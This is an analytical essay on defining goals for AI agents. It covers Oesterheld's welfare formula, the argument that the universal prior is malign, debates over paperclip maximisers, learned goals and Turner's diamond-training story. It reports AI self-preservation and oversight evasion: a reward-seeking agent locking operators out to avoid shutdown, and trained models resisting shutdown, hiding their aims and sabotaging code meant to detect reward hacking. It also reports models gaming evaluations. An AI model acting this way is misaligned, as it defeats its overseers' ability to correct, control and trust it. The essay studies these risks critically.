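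Suppose the structure is a heater with a thermostat, and there are only two candidate goals. Under u1, more heat is always better. Under u2, the room should stay between 19 and 21 degrees. The second goal is more complex, so it gets a prior of 2^−30 against 2^−20 for the first. But a being that only wanted heat would have little reason to add a thermostat. Let it choose this exact device with probability 2^−40, and let a being that wanted a steady temperature choose it with probability 2^−25. Then

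u1: 2^−20 · 2^−40 = 2^−60

u2: 2^−30 · 2^−25 = 2^−55

The more complex goal explains the device better by fifteen bits but is ten bits more complex, so the odds are 2^5, or 32 to 1, in its favour.

Oesterheld still counts the less likely u1, because he defines the structure's welfare in a history h as the sum of P(u | s) · u(h) over all utility functions. With odds of 32 to 1, a history worth 100 under u1 and 1 under u2 has a welfare of about 4, and three quarters of that comes from u1, the goal the heater probably doesn't have. Oesterheld mentions the option of restricting utilities to the range from 0 to 1, which would limit this effect. He leaves open how to compare different individuals' utilities. Doubling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it doubles their weight in a sum.

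The total then includes all structures at all times. Oesterheld expects meaningless structures to get high probabilities only for constant utility functions, which don't affect any decision. But he warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the result. A patch of 100 cells has about 10^30 subsets, each of which counts as a structure. If each had only a 10^−20 probability of caring about something, together they would count for as much as ten billion agents with definite preferences. The sum can also diverge, or depend on the order of its terms, so Oesterheld suggests comparing two histories by adding up the differences between them.

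The formula applies utility functions to whole histories, including the past, which suits UDT because the past can depend on what an agent does now, as in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld also attaches a time to each structure. Without the time, a structure couldn't care about itself without caring equally about identical structures in the same place at other times. This lets him express some of the indexical preferences that Dai's U leaves out.

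A designer who cares about one person could apply the formula to that person's brain alone. The result would depend heavily on P(s | u), since people often fail to do what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that observed behaviour and a preference for simplicity don't determine an irrational agent's preferences. The designer also needs normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply.

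A woman takes a pill on 27 days out of 30. Perhaps she wants to take it every day and forgets 10% of the time, which gives this exact pattern a probability of 0.1^3 · 0.9^27, or about 1 in 17,000. Or perhaps she never forgets and wanted to skip exactly those three days. There are 4,060 ways to choose three days out of 30, so describing this goal takes about 12 extra bits, a penalty of 1 in 4,060. The second explanation is therefore about 4 times as likely. But if the designer assumes from the start that people forget 10% of the time whatever they want, the same record makes the first goal more than 5 times as likely as the second.

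### Blanks in the definitions

A definition can be complete even if nobody can compute what it defines. For example, the universal prior is uncomputable, but it is fully defined once the designer chooses a universal computer. Other parts of the three proposals are still unspecified, or have a formula that nobody has shown to pick out the intended thing.

| Proposal | What it defines | What is still a placeholder |
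|---|---|---|
| Christiano's formal human | A prediction of the person from recorded data and a universal prior, and the rule that U is the person's final output | A response to inputs the person never received, an environment in which reflection goes well, and a way for the AI to reason about the result |
| QACI | Functions that extract a question, replace it and read the answer | A guarantee that they find the copy the user reads, and that failed carvings don't outweigh successful ones |
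| Oesterheld's formula | Bayes' theorem for goals, the welfare of a structure, and the sum over structures and times | P(s \| u), the exact form of P(u), a common scale for utilities, and a translation into real physics |

Oesterheld notes that filling the blank in P(s | u) seems to require a solution to the problem of rational choice, on which decision theorists disagree. A UDT designer who used his formula to write U would need a decision theory for the people in the universe as well as one for the agent.

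### Reasoners inside the prior

Christiano's pointer relies on the universal prior to say what a person would do. In 2016 he argued that this prior may be *malign*, and Mark Xu developed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). It runs roughly as follows:

1. The prior weights programs by their length and ignores their running time. A short program that simulates a universe for billions of years therefore gets a high weight.
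2. Intelligent beings may evolve in some of these universes and gain control of them.
3. The beings may realise that short programs read data from conspicuous places in their universe, and that these data affect the prior.
4. They look for situations in other universes where someone uses the prior to make an important decision. In the conspicuous places, they write the data that this person has already seen, followed by a prediction that serves their own ends.

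The beings' program competes with an honest one that simulates our universe and reads the data there. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both sets of physical laws take 400 bits and that the honest program needs another 1,000 to locate and read the data, for a total of 1,400. The beings' program might need 100 bits for the conspicuous place, and another 500 if the beings devote 2^−500 of their efforts to this particular decision. Its effective length is then 1,000 bits, so it gets 2^400 times the weight of the honest program. The advantage could arise because the beings can ignore places where nothing important happens, while an honest address has to single out one place among all places.

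A record that determines the goal of a powerful AI would be an obvious target. The beings would reproduce D perfectly and then supply whatever answer they wanted H to give. Christiano listed a similar hazard in 2011, where a simulator with far greater resources controls what the simulated person appears to say. QACI has a related weakness if it gives weight to simulated universes that contain the same question with a forged answer.

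In 2024 a critic on LessWrong objected that the universal prior is uncomputable. The beings live inside a program, so they can't compute the prior or simulate anyone who does. They can only simulate people who use some computable approximation, and influencing the prior isn't the same as influencing the approximation.

The critic added that if the approximation runs the beings' own program, the beings are simulating themselves, and each layer of simulation is slower than the one outside it. By the time their simulation reaches the moment when someone reads their message, that moment may already be in their own past. The critic also argued that practical approximations would favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate whole galaxies before it prints anything is extremely slow. The beings could therefore end up with influence only over the true prior, which they don't understand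 well enough to exploit, even if they understand the practical approximations.

Defenders replied that the beings don't need an exact simulation. If ten experts advise a government, one of them can guess how it will choose among them without building a copy of the government. The critic answered that some approximations leave out what matters. A model of air flow that ignores the thin layer next to an aircraft's wing gets the forces on the wing badly wrong, however thin the layer is. One defender accepted that the argument would fail if self-reference had a similar effect, but thought it probably didn't. A chess program can play well even if it treats the moves deep in its search as random.

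One way around the self-reference is a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. One commenter suspected that any message the beings sent through such an oracle would be noise. Another replied that if only two of 2^100 possible messages are self-consistent, the oracle still conveys 99 bits.

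Several people shifted their positions during the exchange. One commenter wrote down the definition of the prior, worked through an example, and was surprised to conclude that Christiano was right, provided that someone approximates the prior with enough computing power to run the manipulated programs. Another thought the objection was basically correct but would have called the hypothetical confused rather than the argument wrong, because the answer depends on how someone gets access to an uncomputable prior. The critic came close to agreeing with a defender that manipulation was possible in principle but that probably nobody would do it. The critic reasoned that the beings are also trying to work out which universe they live in, and would lose if everybody manipulated everybody else. The defender thought it more likely that sensible agents would not trust the unfiltered prior.

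The objection seems weaker against Christiano's formal human than against a practical predictor. His definition refers to the exact prior, and a person in a computable universe can write that definition down without computing anything. The beings would only need to find such a person and work out what answer would benefit them. The AI would still have to reason about the prior, though, and an AI that reasoned badly might never notice the forgery. It is also unknown whether the beings exist and what they want. *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform* proposes a field called *metacosmology* to study which simple mathematical laws produce intelligent life and what utility functions that life would have.

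Distant reasoners might also use threats. A commenter on *an argument against indirect normativity* accepts that a remote attacker could take control of an AI through blackmail, but adds that AIs with directly specified goals have the same problem. The remedy would be a design under which blackmail never benefits the blackmailer, but the commenter says nobody yet knows how to describe one in general. The proof-searching agent that refused to pay over the virus handled only one simple case.

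A designer could try to protect the pointer with a prior that penalises slow programs. If a program's weight halves each time its running time doubles, a simulation of 10^120 steps incurs a penalty of about 400 bits. But the intended program, which simulates our universe, incurs about the same penalty, so it gains no advantage over a forgery of similar length. A penalty harsh enough to exclude both would leave only direct models of the person's brain, and the designer would then need a record D detailed enough to determine roughly 10^14 connections.

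## Does the difficulty make dangerous goals unlikely?

In June 2012, a LessWrong commenter argued that people had little to fear from a paperclip maximiser because goals for UDT were so hard to write. The commenter was responding to supporters of the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a research organisation which warned that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity in pursuit of almost any goal. The commenter said these supporters relied on a utility function that somehow returns the true number of paperclips in the universe. Under Slepnev's proposal for UDT, such a function seemed very hard to supply, because the agent would have to simulate an entire multiverse from the big bang onwards and find itself inside. The commenter concluded that it was "laughably hard" to make a dangerous goal.

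The argument has roughly these steps:

1. An AI is a danger to humanity only if it has a material goal, meaning a goal about physical things in the world.
2. To give an AI a material goal, somebody has to define it for every universe the AI might be in, and the AI has to find itself in those universes.
3. This is extremely hard.
4. Useful AI doesn't need it, so nobody will do it as a by-product of ordinary work.
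5. A dangerous AI is therefore unlikely, unless somebody goes to great trouble to build one.

The commenter's example of useful AI is a program that searches for the microchip design variables that give the best performance. This goal is easy to define because the description of the chip and the formula for its performance are already mathematical. Wanting a better chip to exist is a different goal and much harder to define. The commenter added that an AI could protect itself only if it connected its abstract idea of itself with the electrons in its hardware, and that it would also need some reason not to tamper with its own reward. The commenter compared working on these problems for the sake of useful AI to designing better nuclear bombs in the belief that exploding them underground is the only way to generate nuclear power.

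Most of the difficulties are real. Nobody has a general method for recognising paperclips in unfamiliar physics, and a pointer to a person who could recognise them might pick out the wrong person. But these difficulties make dangerous goals unlikely only if every route to a dangerous AI runs into them.

### Danger without a material goal

An agent that cares only about its reward can still have reasons to control the world. Suppose it has seized its reward channel and gives itself a reward of 1 every minute, while its operators have a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching it off each minute. It can expect a total reward of about 1,000. If it could lock the operators out and reduce the chance to 1 in a million, it could expect about a million. The agent only needs to predict what will happen to its reward, so its utility function doesn't have to define an operator or a lock.

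The commenter answered that AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, would be superintelligent with enough computing power but couldn't try to avoid being shut down, because it doesn't identify itself with any physical system. This is a fair description of AIXI, which doesn't model itself as part of the world it predicts. But the limitation comes from AIXI's design, and a reward-seeking agent whose model of the world included its own hardware wouldn't have it. Even AIXI could learn from experience that its reward falls when people interfere with the reward channel, and try to stop them.

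Goals about formal systems can also require resources. *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* suggests that a superintelligence asked to play Go as well as possible, or to prove Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, might turn all available matter into a computer. A commenter replied that it's easier to build a program that does these tasks without understanding them. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, finds winning moves without understanding what Go is.

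The danger of such a program seems to depend more on the actions it considers than on its goal. The chip program compares rows of numbers, so it never considers getting a second computer. An agent with the same goal and an internet connection might discover that it can search faster by renting more machines. In another LessWrong discussion, somebody offered "find a valid proof of this theorem" as a goal that everyone understands. Someone replied that a correct proof is easy to define, but an agent with limited time also has to decide what to do before it finds one. It has to keep its hardware running, which requires making decisions about the physical world under uncertainty.

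So an AI can be dangerous without a goal about the material world, but only if it has a model of the physical world and some way of acting on it, both of which the chip program lacks.

### One universe may be enough

UDT requires a goal to be defined in every possible universe, but an agent can be dangerous without such a definition. An agent that updates can concentrate on universes like the one it sees. It can endanger people here even if its goal makes no sense in a Game of Life grid. Its goal only has to work approximately in one universe. Hibbard's model-based utilities, for instance, only have to match the model the agent has learned.

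The commenter also overstated what Slepnev's agent has to do. Its goal, making a chosen bitstring more probable, takes only a few lines to write. The agent could reason about the effects of its actions without simulating the multiverse or having a separate routine for finding itself, but nobody can supply the mathematical intuition it would need for this. The commenter was probably right that nobody could build this agent in 2012, but wrong to blame the definition of its goal.

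The bitstring maximiser also wouldn't make paperclips, since it would prefer to fill disks with copies of the string. It could still be dangerous, because it would need matter for the disks. A goal that completely fails to specify paperclips can still lead an agent to use up everything people need to live.

### Are simple goals easier to build?

Supporters of the Singularity Institute could accept that all goals are hard to specify and still argue that a simple one is the most likely to appear first. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom says that an AI with a simple final goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values. His examples are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi, and maximising the number of paperclips that will exist in the AI's future.

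*We cannot directly choose an AGI's utility function* quotes and disputes this passage. A program that calculates the digits of pi would be easy to write, but it would not want anything. It isn't obvious how to build a very intelligent machine that wants to calculate them, or that this would be easier than building one that wants something more complicated.

Bostrom only compares the difficulty of two tasks, so he could be right even if both are far beyond anyone's ability. The digits of pi, one of his three goals, already have a mathematical definition, but sand and paperclips need the kind of translation that makes material goals hard. In the discussion under the post, one commenter proposed building the AI's model of the world so that certain variables are easy to find. For example, a hand-written physics simulation might have a data structure that records the number of grains of sand.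 Someone else asked how this would work in a learned model if the designer's assumptions about sand were partly wrong. Another commenter suggested that a system that could turn "count the grains of sand" into a goal could also do so with "count the grains of sand without causing harm", or even "do what is good". Translating the vaguer instructions might lose more of their meaning, but it isn't clear at which instruction the problems would begin.

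Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the claim is that intelligence can serve any "compact" goal. He challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of several such statements he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but said the rest had so much jargon that he didn't know whether he agreed. "Compact" is hard to interpret because the length of a description depends on the language. For example, the English word "paperclip" has nine letters, but nobody knows how long a description of a paperclip would be in the terms of an unknown physics.

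One LessWrong commenter, who had worked for a year at the Singularity Institute, argued that human values are easier to specify than paperclips. Paperclips depend on all of human evolution, just as human values do, and also on a lot of accidental culture. A description that starts from the laws of physics might therefore reach human values first. An AI could also find people by examining the process that created it, or by searching the universe for things that optimise.

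Other commenters thought that a paperclip would take about a hundred bytes to describe. One of them wrote a recipe:

- Take a wire 10 cm long and 1 mm thick, made of 99.8% iron and 0.2% carbon.
- Bend it into half-circles between 2 and 2.5 cm from one end, between 2.75 and 3.25 cm, and between 5.25 and 5.75 cm.
- Make all the bends in the same direction, so that the wire forms an inward spiral.

The recipe is short only for a reader who already knows what iron and centimetres are. Another proposal tries to use examples instead of a description. The AI examines a million paperclips from different manufacturers, picks the 10,000 most alike, and counts as a paperclip anything that resembles them closely enough in every respect.

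Somebody objected by replacing "paperclip" with "person". Applied to people, the same procedure would exclude anyone unusual, which would be terrible. But a paperclip maximiser loses almost nothing if its definition excludes plastic clips, because it can make steel ones. This is a good reason to think Bostrom's comparison is right. A designer who wants paperclips can leave out most real paperclips, as long as the definition doesn't include non-paperclips that are easier to make. Excluding those is the hard part, because the maximiser will search for the easiest object to make that qualifies.

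The claim that values are easier to specify than paperclips seems doubtful even if the AI starts by finding people. Once it could read concepts out of a human brain and match them with words, picking one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take only about 17 more bits, and that word could be "paperclip". To extract a person's values, it would also have to separate what they want from the mistakes they make, and behaviour alone doesn't determine which is which.

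People also use "paperclip maximiser" as a name for any agent that fills the universe with something worthless. Paperclips may be hard to define, but many other goals would lead to the same disaster. A commenter in another discussion on the forum thought that nobody was likely to create a paperclip maximiser by accident, because the goal is too complex, but that very simple utility functions were easier to implement, therefore more likely, and usually dangerous. Two examples were curiosity and a drive to control one's surroundings. Researchers already had some ideas about how to define both in computable terms, and neither definition would have to mention any particular kind of object.

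*We cannot directly choose an AGI's utility function* leads to a similar worry. External rewards are often too rare to teach an agent much, so developers have a reason to also reward it for finding interesting patterns. In the discussion, the post's author expects that such an agent could come to value knowledge and computing power almost without limit. It could then be hostile to people, even though its developers added curiosity only to help it learn.

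### Acting in the world without a definition

The commenter in the 2012 exchange thought that useful AI would look nothing like a maximiser. It might be a network of machines that follow a common protocol for cooperation, with humans as slow members. The rules that prevent the machines from fighting one another would then protect people too. A critic replied that these machines wouldn't need people and would preserve them only as a side effect. Another participant pointed out that no law of nature had protected the world from computer viruses, and that none could rule out AIs that try to take over the world, since humans can already try. This shows that such an AI is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one.

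In the later discussion about curiosity and control, one participant divided AI into three kinds: programs that answer a question and then stop, agents with a limited job and a kill switch, and agents with wide powers over everything else. The participant thought nobody would have an incentive to build the last kind, because democrats don't trust benevolent dictators, dictators don't want a superhuman rival, and an army has no use for a weapon that might attack it.

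Another participant answered by quoting a survey of the pressures on designers to make systems autonomous. Trading algorithms act within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. Operators of some missile defence systems have only a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Someone losing a war might release a dangerous AI because certain defeat looked worse. The first participant replied that safeguards had grown along with autonomy, and that trading systems now had more freedom and stronger overrides.

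Neither of them could settle how long safeguards will keep up. But the trading algorithm is already a counterexample to part of the 2012 argument. It acts in the world and people find it useful, yet its designers never had to define money in terms of quantum fields, because they could give it an account balance as a number. The commenter was right that useful AI doesn't require a goal defined over universes, but this is also true of useful agents that act in the world.

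### Petersen's hopeful argument

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen agrees that even a paperclip goal is hard to specify, and uses this to argue that a superintelligence might turn out to be ethical. He asks whether staples and C-clamps count as paperclips, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or snaps on first use. He also asks whether an object is still a paperclip if nobody could ever use it because all the paper and people have become paperclips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the maximiser is much less of a threat.

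His argument goes as follows:

1. Nobody can program a goal of any real complexity in advance, so a superintelligence with such a goal has to learn it.
2. Learning requires a standard of correctness. If the standard is another goal, then that goal was the agent's final goal all along, and if there is no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen's way out is to use coherence as the standard. The agent adjusts its beliefs and the possible versions of its goal until they fit together. It would reject a version that both required and prohibited clips under 20 nanometres, for example.
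3. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between an agent's future self and a descendant.
4. The same holds in the other direction. The agent descends from its designers, so their purposes are relevant to what its own goal is. It can work out that they wanted paperclips they could use.
5. There is no sharp line between the designers and other people either. The agent therefore tries to reconcile everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

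The weakest step seems to be the inference from the designers' purposes to the agent's own. A woman can understand exactly why her parents wanted her to become a doctor and still not want to be one. Coherence might require an agent to plan with its copies and successors, who will carry out its plans, but it doesn't obviously require the agent to adopt its designers' plans. Petersen reports that the philosopher Allan Gibbard objected to a related view on the grounds that it seems possible to imagine a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering.

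Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because several plausible claims all have to be true. Six independent claims, each 82% likely, would give about that figure. He makes an exception for goals simple enough not to need learning. A designer could perhaps specify one prototypical paperclip very precisely, by its alloy, shape and size, and tell the AI to make as many as possible. In that case, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble".

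A precise prototype would still have to be matched to the AI's physics, so it might not be simple enough for the exception. Petersen wonders whether a change in the AI's basic picture of the world would make any simple goal complex. The commenter in the 2012 exchange infers from the difficulty of writing a goal that the AI won't have that goal, whereas Petersen infers that the AI will have to learn one.

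### Goals that nobody writes down

A *learned goal* is one that an agent acquires through training, without anyone defining it. In one common method, people rate a large number of situations, and a neural network learns to predict their ratings. The result is a function u_θ(x), where x is a situation and θ stands for the millions or billions of numbers adjusted in training. An agent can then choose the plan whose predicted result has the highest value of u_θ. If the goal is to make paperclips, the people rating the examples have to recognise paperclips, but they don't have to define them.

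Some alignment researchers use the term *wrapper mind* for an agent whose planner is separate from its fixed utility function, as in AIXI. One critic argues that nobody could write such a function for a complex goal in a complex world, because it would have to give a consistent value to anything the planner can imagine. A function of the agent's observations would stop counting a paperclip whenever the agent looked away. Somebody would have to write a function of the agent's internal model before the model existed, which is also a drawback of Hibbard's function. The critic concludes that advanced agents' goals will be learned.

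The commenter pointed to this same difficulty in 2012. It seems to be a good argument against hand-written goals, but it doesn't guarantee that an AI will have no goals.

Learned functions are useful even where the goal has an exact definition. In chess, the rules determine who has won, but a program also has to judge positions in which nobody has won yet. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, used a formula that people had written, based on the pieces and their positions. AlphaGo learned its estimates for Go from games. The estimates may be inaccurate or even inconsistent, but they guide the choice of moves.

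Planning makes the errors in a learned function worse. Suppose a thousand plans are each worth 10, and the learned function's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which will be about 13.2 on average. If it considers a million plans, the highest estimate will be about 14.9, but the chosen plan will still be worth only 10. If the learned function makes larger errors in strange situations, the planner will tend to choose plans that lead to them.

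The critic finds this partly reassuring. A plan that exploits random errors would look incoherent and wouldn't competently pursue some alien goal. The accuracy of an AI's learned function would then limit how effectively the AI could pursue its goal. People might also be able to correct the function by training it on more examples.

But money, computing power and freedom from interference help with many goals, and an agent could be confused about its final goal and still be right that these would help. The critic acknowledges that an agent with a mangled goal could take over, and that the risk depends on how much the mangling reduces its ability to seek power. We can't infer the size of that reduction from how hard it is to define a paperclip.

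Training also doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue what its trainers reward. In *reinforcement learning*, a program adjusts an agent so that behaviour that earned a reward becomes more likely. The agent might end up following a fixed routine, or it might pursue something that happened to accompany the reward during training. If a robot is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is at the end of a corridor, it may learn to go to doors or only to the ends of corridors.

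### Training an agent to want diamonds

A 2022 exchange about diamonds concerned whether training could give an AI a goal about the material world. Yudkowsky's diamond problem was to find a formula that would make an agent maximise diamond. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner instead tells a story in which trainers use fairly ordinary methods to produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. He stresses that he is making up the details and that the story isn't his best guess about how advanced AI will arise.

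Turner thinks of an agent's values as *shards*, learned influences on its decisions that become active in certain situations. His training goes like this:

1. A large network learns to predict many kinds of data, with more material about diamonds than usual. It should then already have a concept of a diamond.
2. A robot controlled by the network learns to imitate people, some of whom are walking towards diamonds. It then gets a reward for approaching a diamond, and a penalty for approaching some other object in the same place.
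3. The robot faces harder and harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, and finds a diamond at the end of each.
4. The trainers offer it gambles. If it takes two diamonds for certain it gets a negative reward, and if it takes a 50% chance of five it gets a positive one. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so this should make the agent want as many as possible.
5. Once the agent understands how training changes it, it protects its interest in diamonds, because an agent that stopped caring about them would make fewer.

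In the story, the AI eventually kills everyone and makes an enormous number of diamonds. Turner counts this as a success because he is asking only whether the AI will end up making diamonds. Nobody in the story writes a definition of diamond. The agent steers towards whatever its own model represents as a typical diamond, and Turner thinks this avoids questions about how pure a diamond has to be or which arrangements of molecules count.

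A critic replied that a robot trained only around diamonds would never become very intelligent. If the trainers added tasks that required thought, the rewards would also produce goals about understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The agent might learn to like glittering things, or being close to diamonds, instead of wanting diamonds to exist. The critic worried most about what happens when the agent reflects on its conflicting values. For example, someone may enjoy insulting their opponents and also feel slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is the stronger feeling, but it won't necessarily survive reflection.

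Turner answered that the mazes and chess games already require thought. He agreed that the agent would acquire other values, but asked why they should replace its interest in diamonds rather than exist alongside it. He argued that if that interest is strong when the agent settles on its final goal, the agent will reject any goal that leads to no diamonds. The argument is reasonable if the interest is strong and really about diamonds, but the training has to produce such an interest. Turner regards failure to form the right interest as one of the main ways the story could go wrong.

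Errors in the rewards are another problem. Suppose the trainers judge 1,000 approaches and get ten wrong. An agent that wants diamonds will match 990 of the judgements, while one that wants whatever the trainers reward could match all 1,000. A commenter warned that training would then favour an interest in the judging process. Turner envisaged people watching the robot only 50 to 1,000 times, so they might make very few mistakes. He also thought occasional mistakes would do little harm.

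Both sides of the wider dispute appealed to human reproduction. Evolution gave people many partial desires, such as for sex and for their children's safety, rather than a single desire to spread their genes. One commenter noted that intelligent people still have children. Another replied that people with more education and income tend to have fewer, and that many prefer sex with contraception, or pets, to having children. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to stay steady, and at 1.5 it would shrink by more than 95% in ten generations. The example seems to show that learned goals can survive a large increase in ability for a while, but that new technology can stop them from serving their original purpose.

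In December 2022, Turner added a note saying he was not aiming for a diamond *maximiser* in his story. He thought it would be extremely hard to get an agent that, after reflection, settled on optimising a single quantity such as diamonds. He also left open what would happen if the agent believed it was a robot and then discovered it was running on a server farm. Its desire to be near diamonds might no longer mean anything, which is a version of the ontological crisis de Blanc described.

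Turner and his critic therefore agree, in effect, with part of the 2012 argument. Giving an AI one exact, permanent goal about the material world looks very hard, even with training. They disagree about whether the resulting world would contain many diamonds. The critic expects an agent trained this way to fill the universe with something other than diamond, which would be no better for the people living in it.

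### What trained systems have done

Experiments with language models offer some evidence about learned goals, mostly from studies of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) collected more than a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the evaluation of a harmless task, such as writing a poem or a simple function. They trained several models to imitate the examples. The models then gamed other kinds of evaluation and preferred graders who knew less. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also tried to avoid being shut down and gave some users dangerous advice, although the training examples contained neither behavior.

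In that experiment the models copied hacks the researchers had chosen. MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, let a model learn by trial and error. They first gave it documents or instructions describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where some of these tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also did two things nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear harmless while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

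These results count against the assumption that an AI can have harmful aims only if somebody defines them. In the second experiment, the trainers rewarded the model for passing tests, and it developed a tendency to undermine research on its own cheating. The model knew a great deal about people and computers from its earlier training, so it could act on such an aim without a formal definition of either.

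These experiments are much weaker evidence that training produces a stable material goal. In the second experiment, when the researchers used a few words in the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but mostly stopped generalising to sabotage and deception. This fits better with the model having learned what sort of character it is supposed to be than with it having acquired a fixed goal about the world. The sabotage also occurred in tests the researchers had set up, and the 12% rate is far below what would be expected of an agent that takes every opportunity to pursue one aim.
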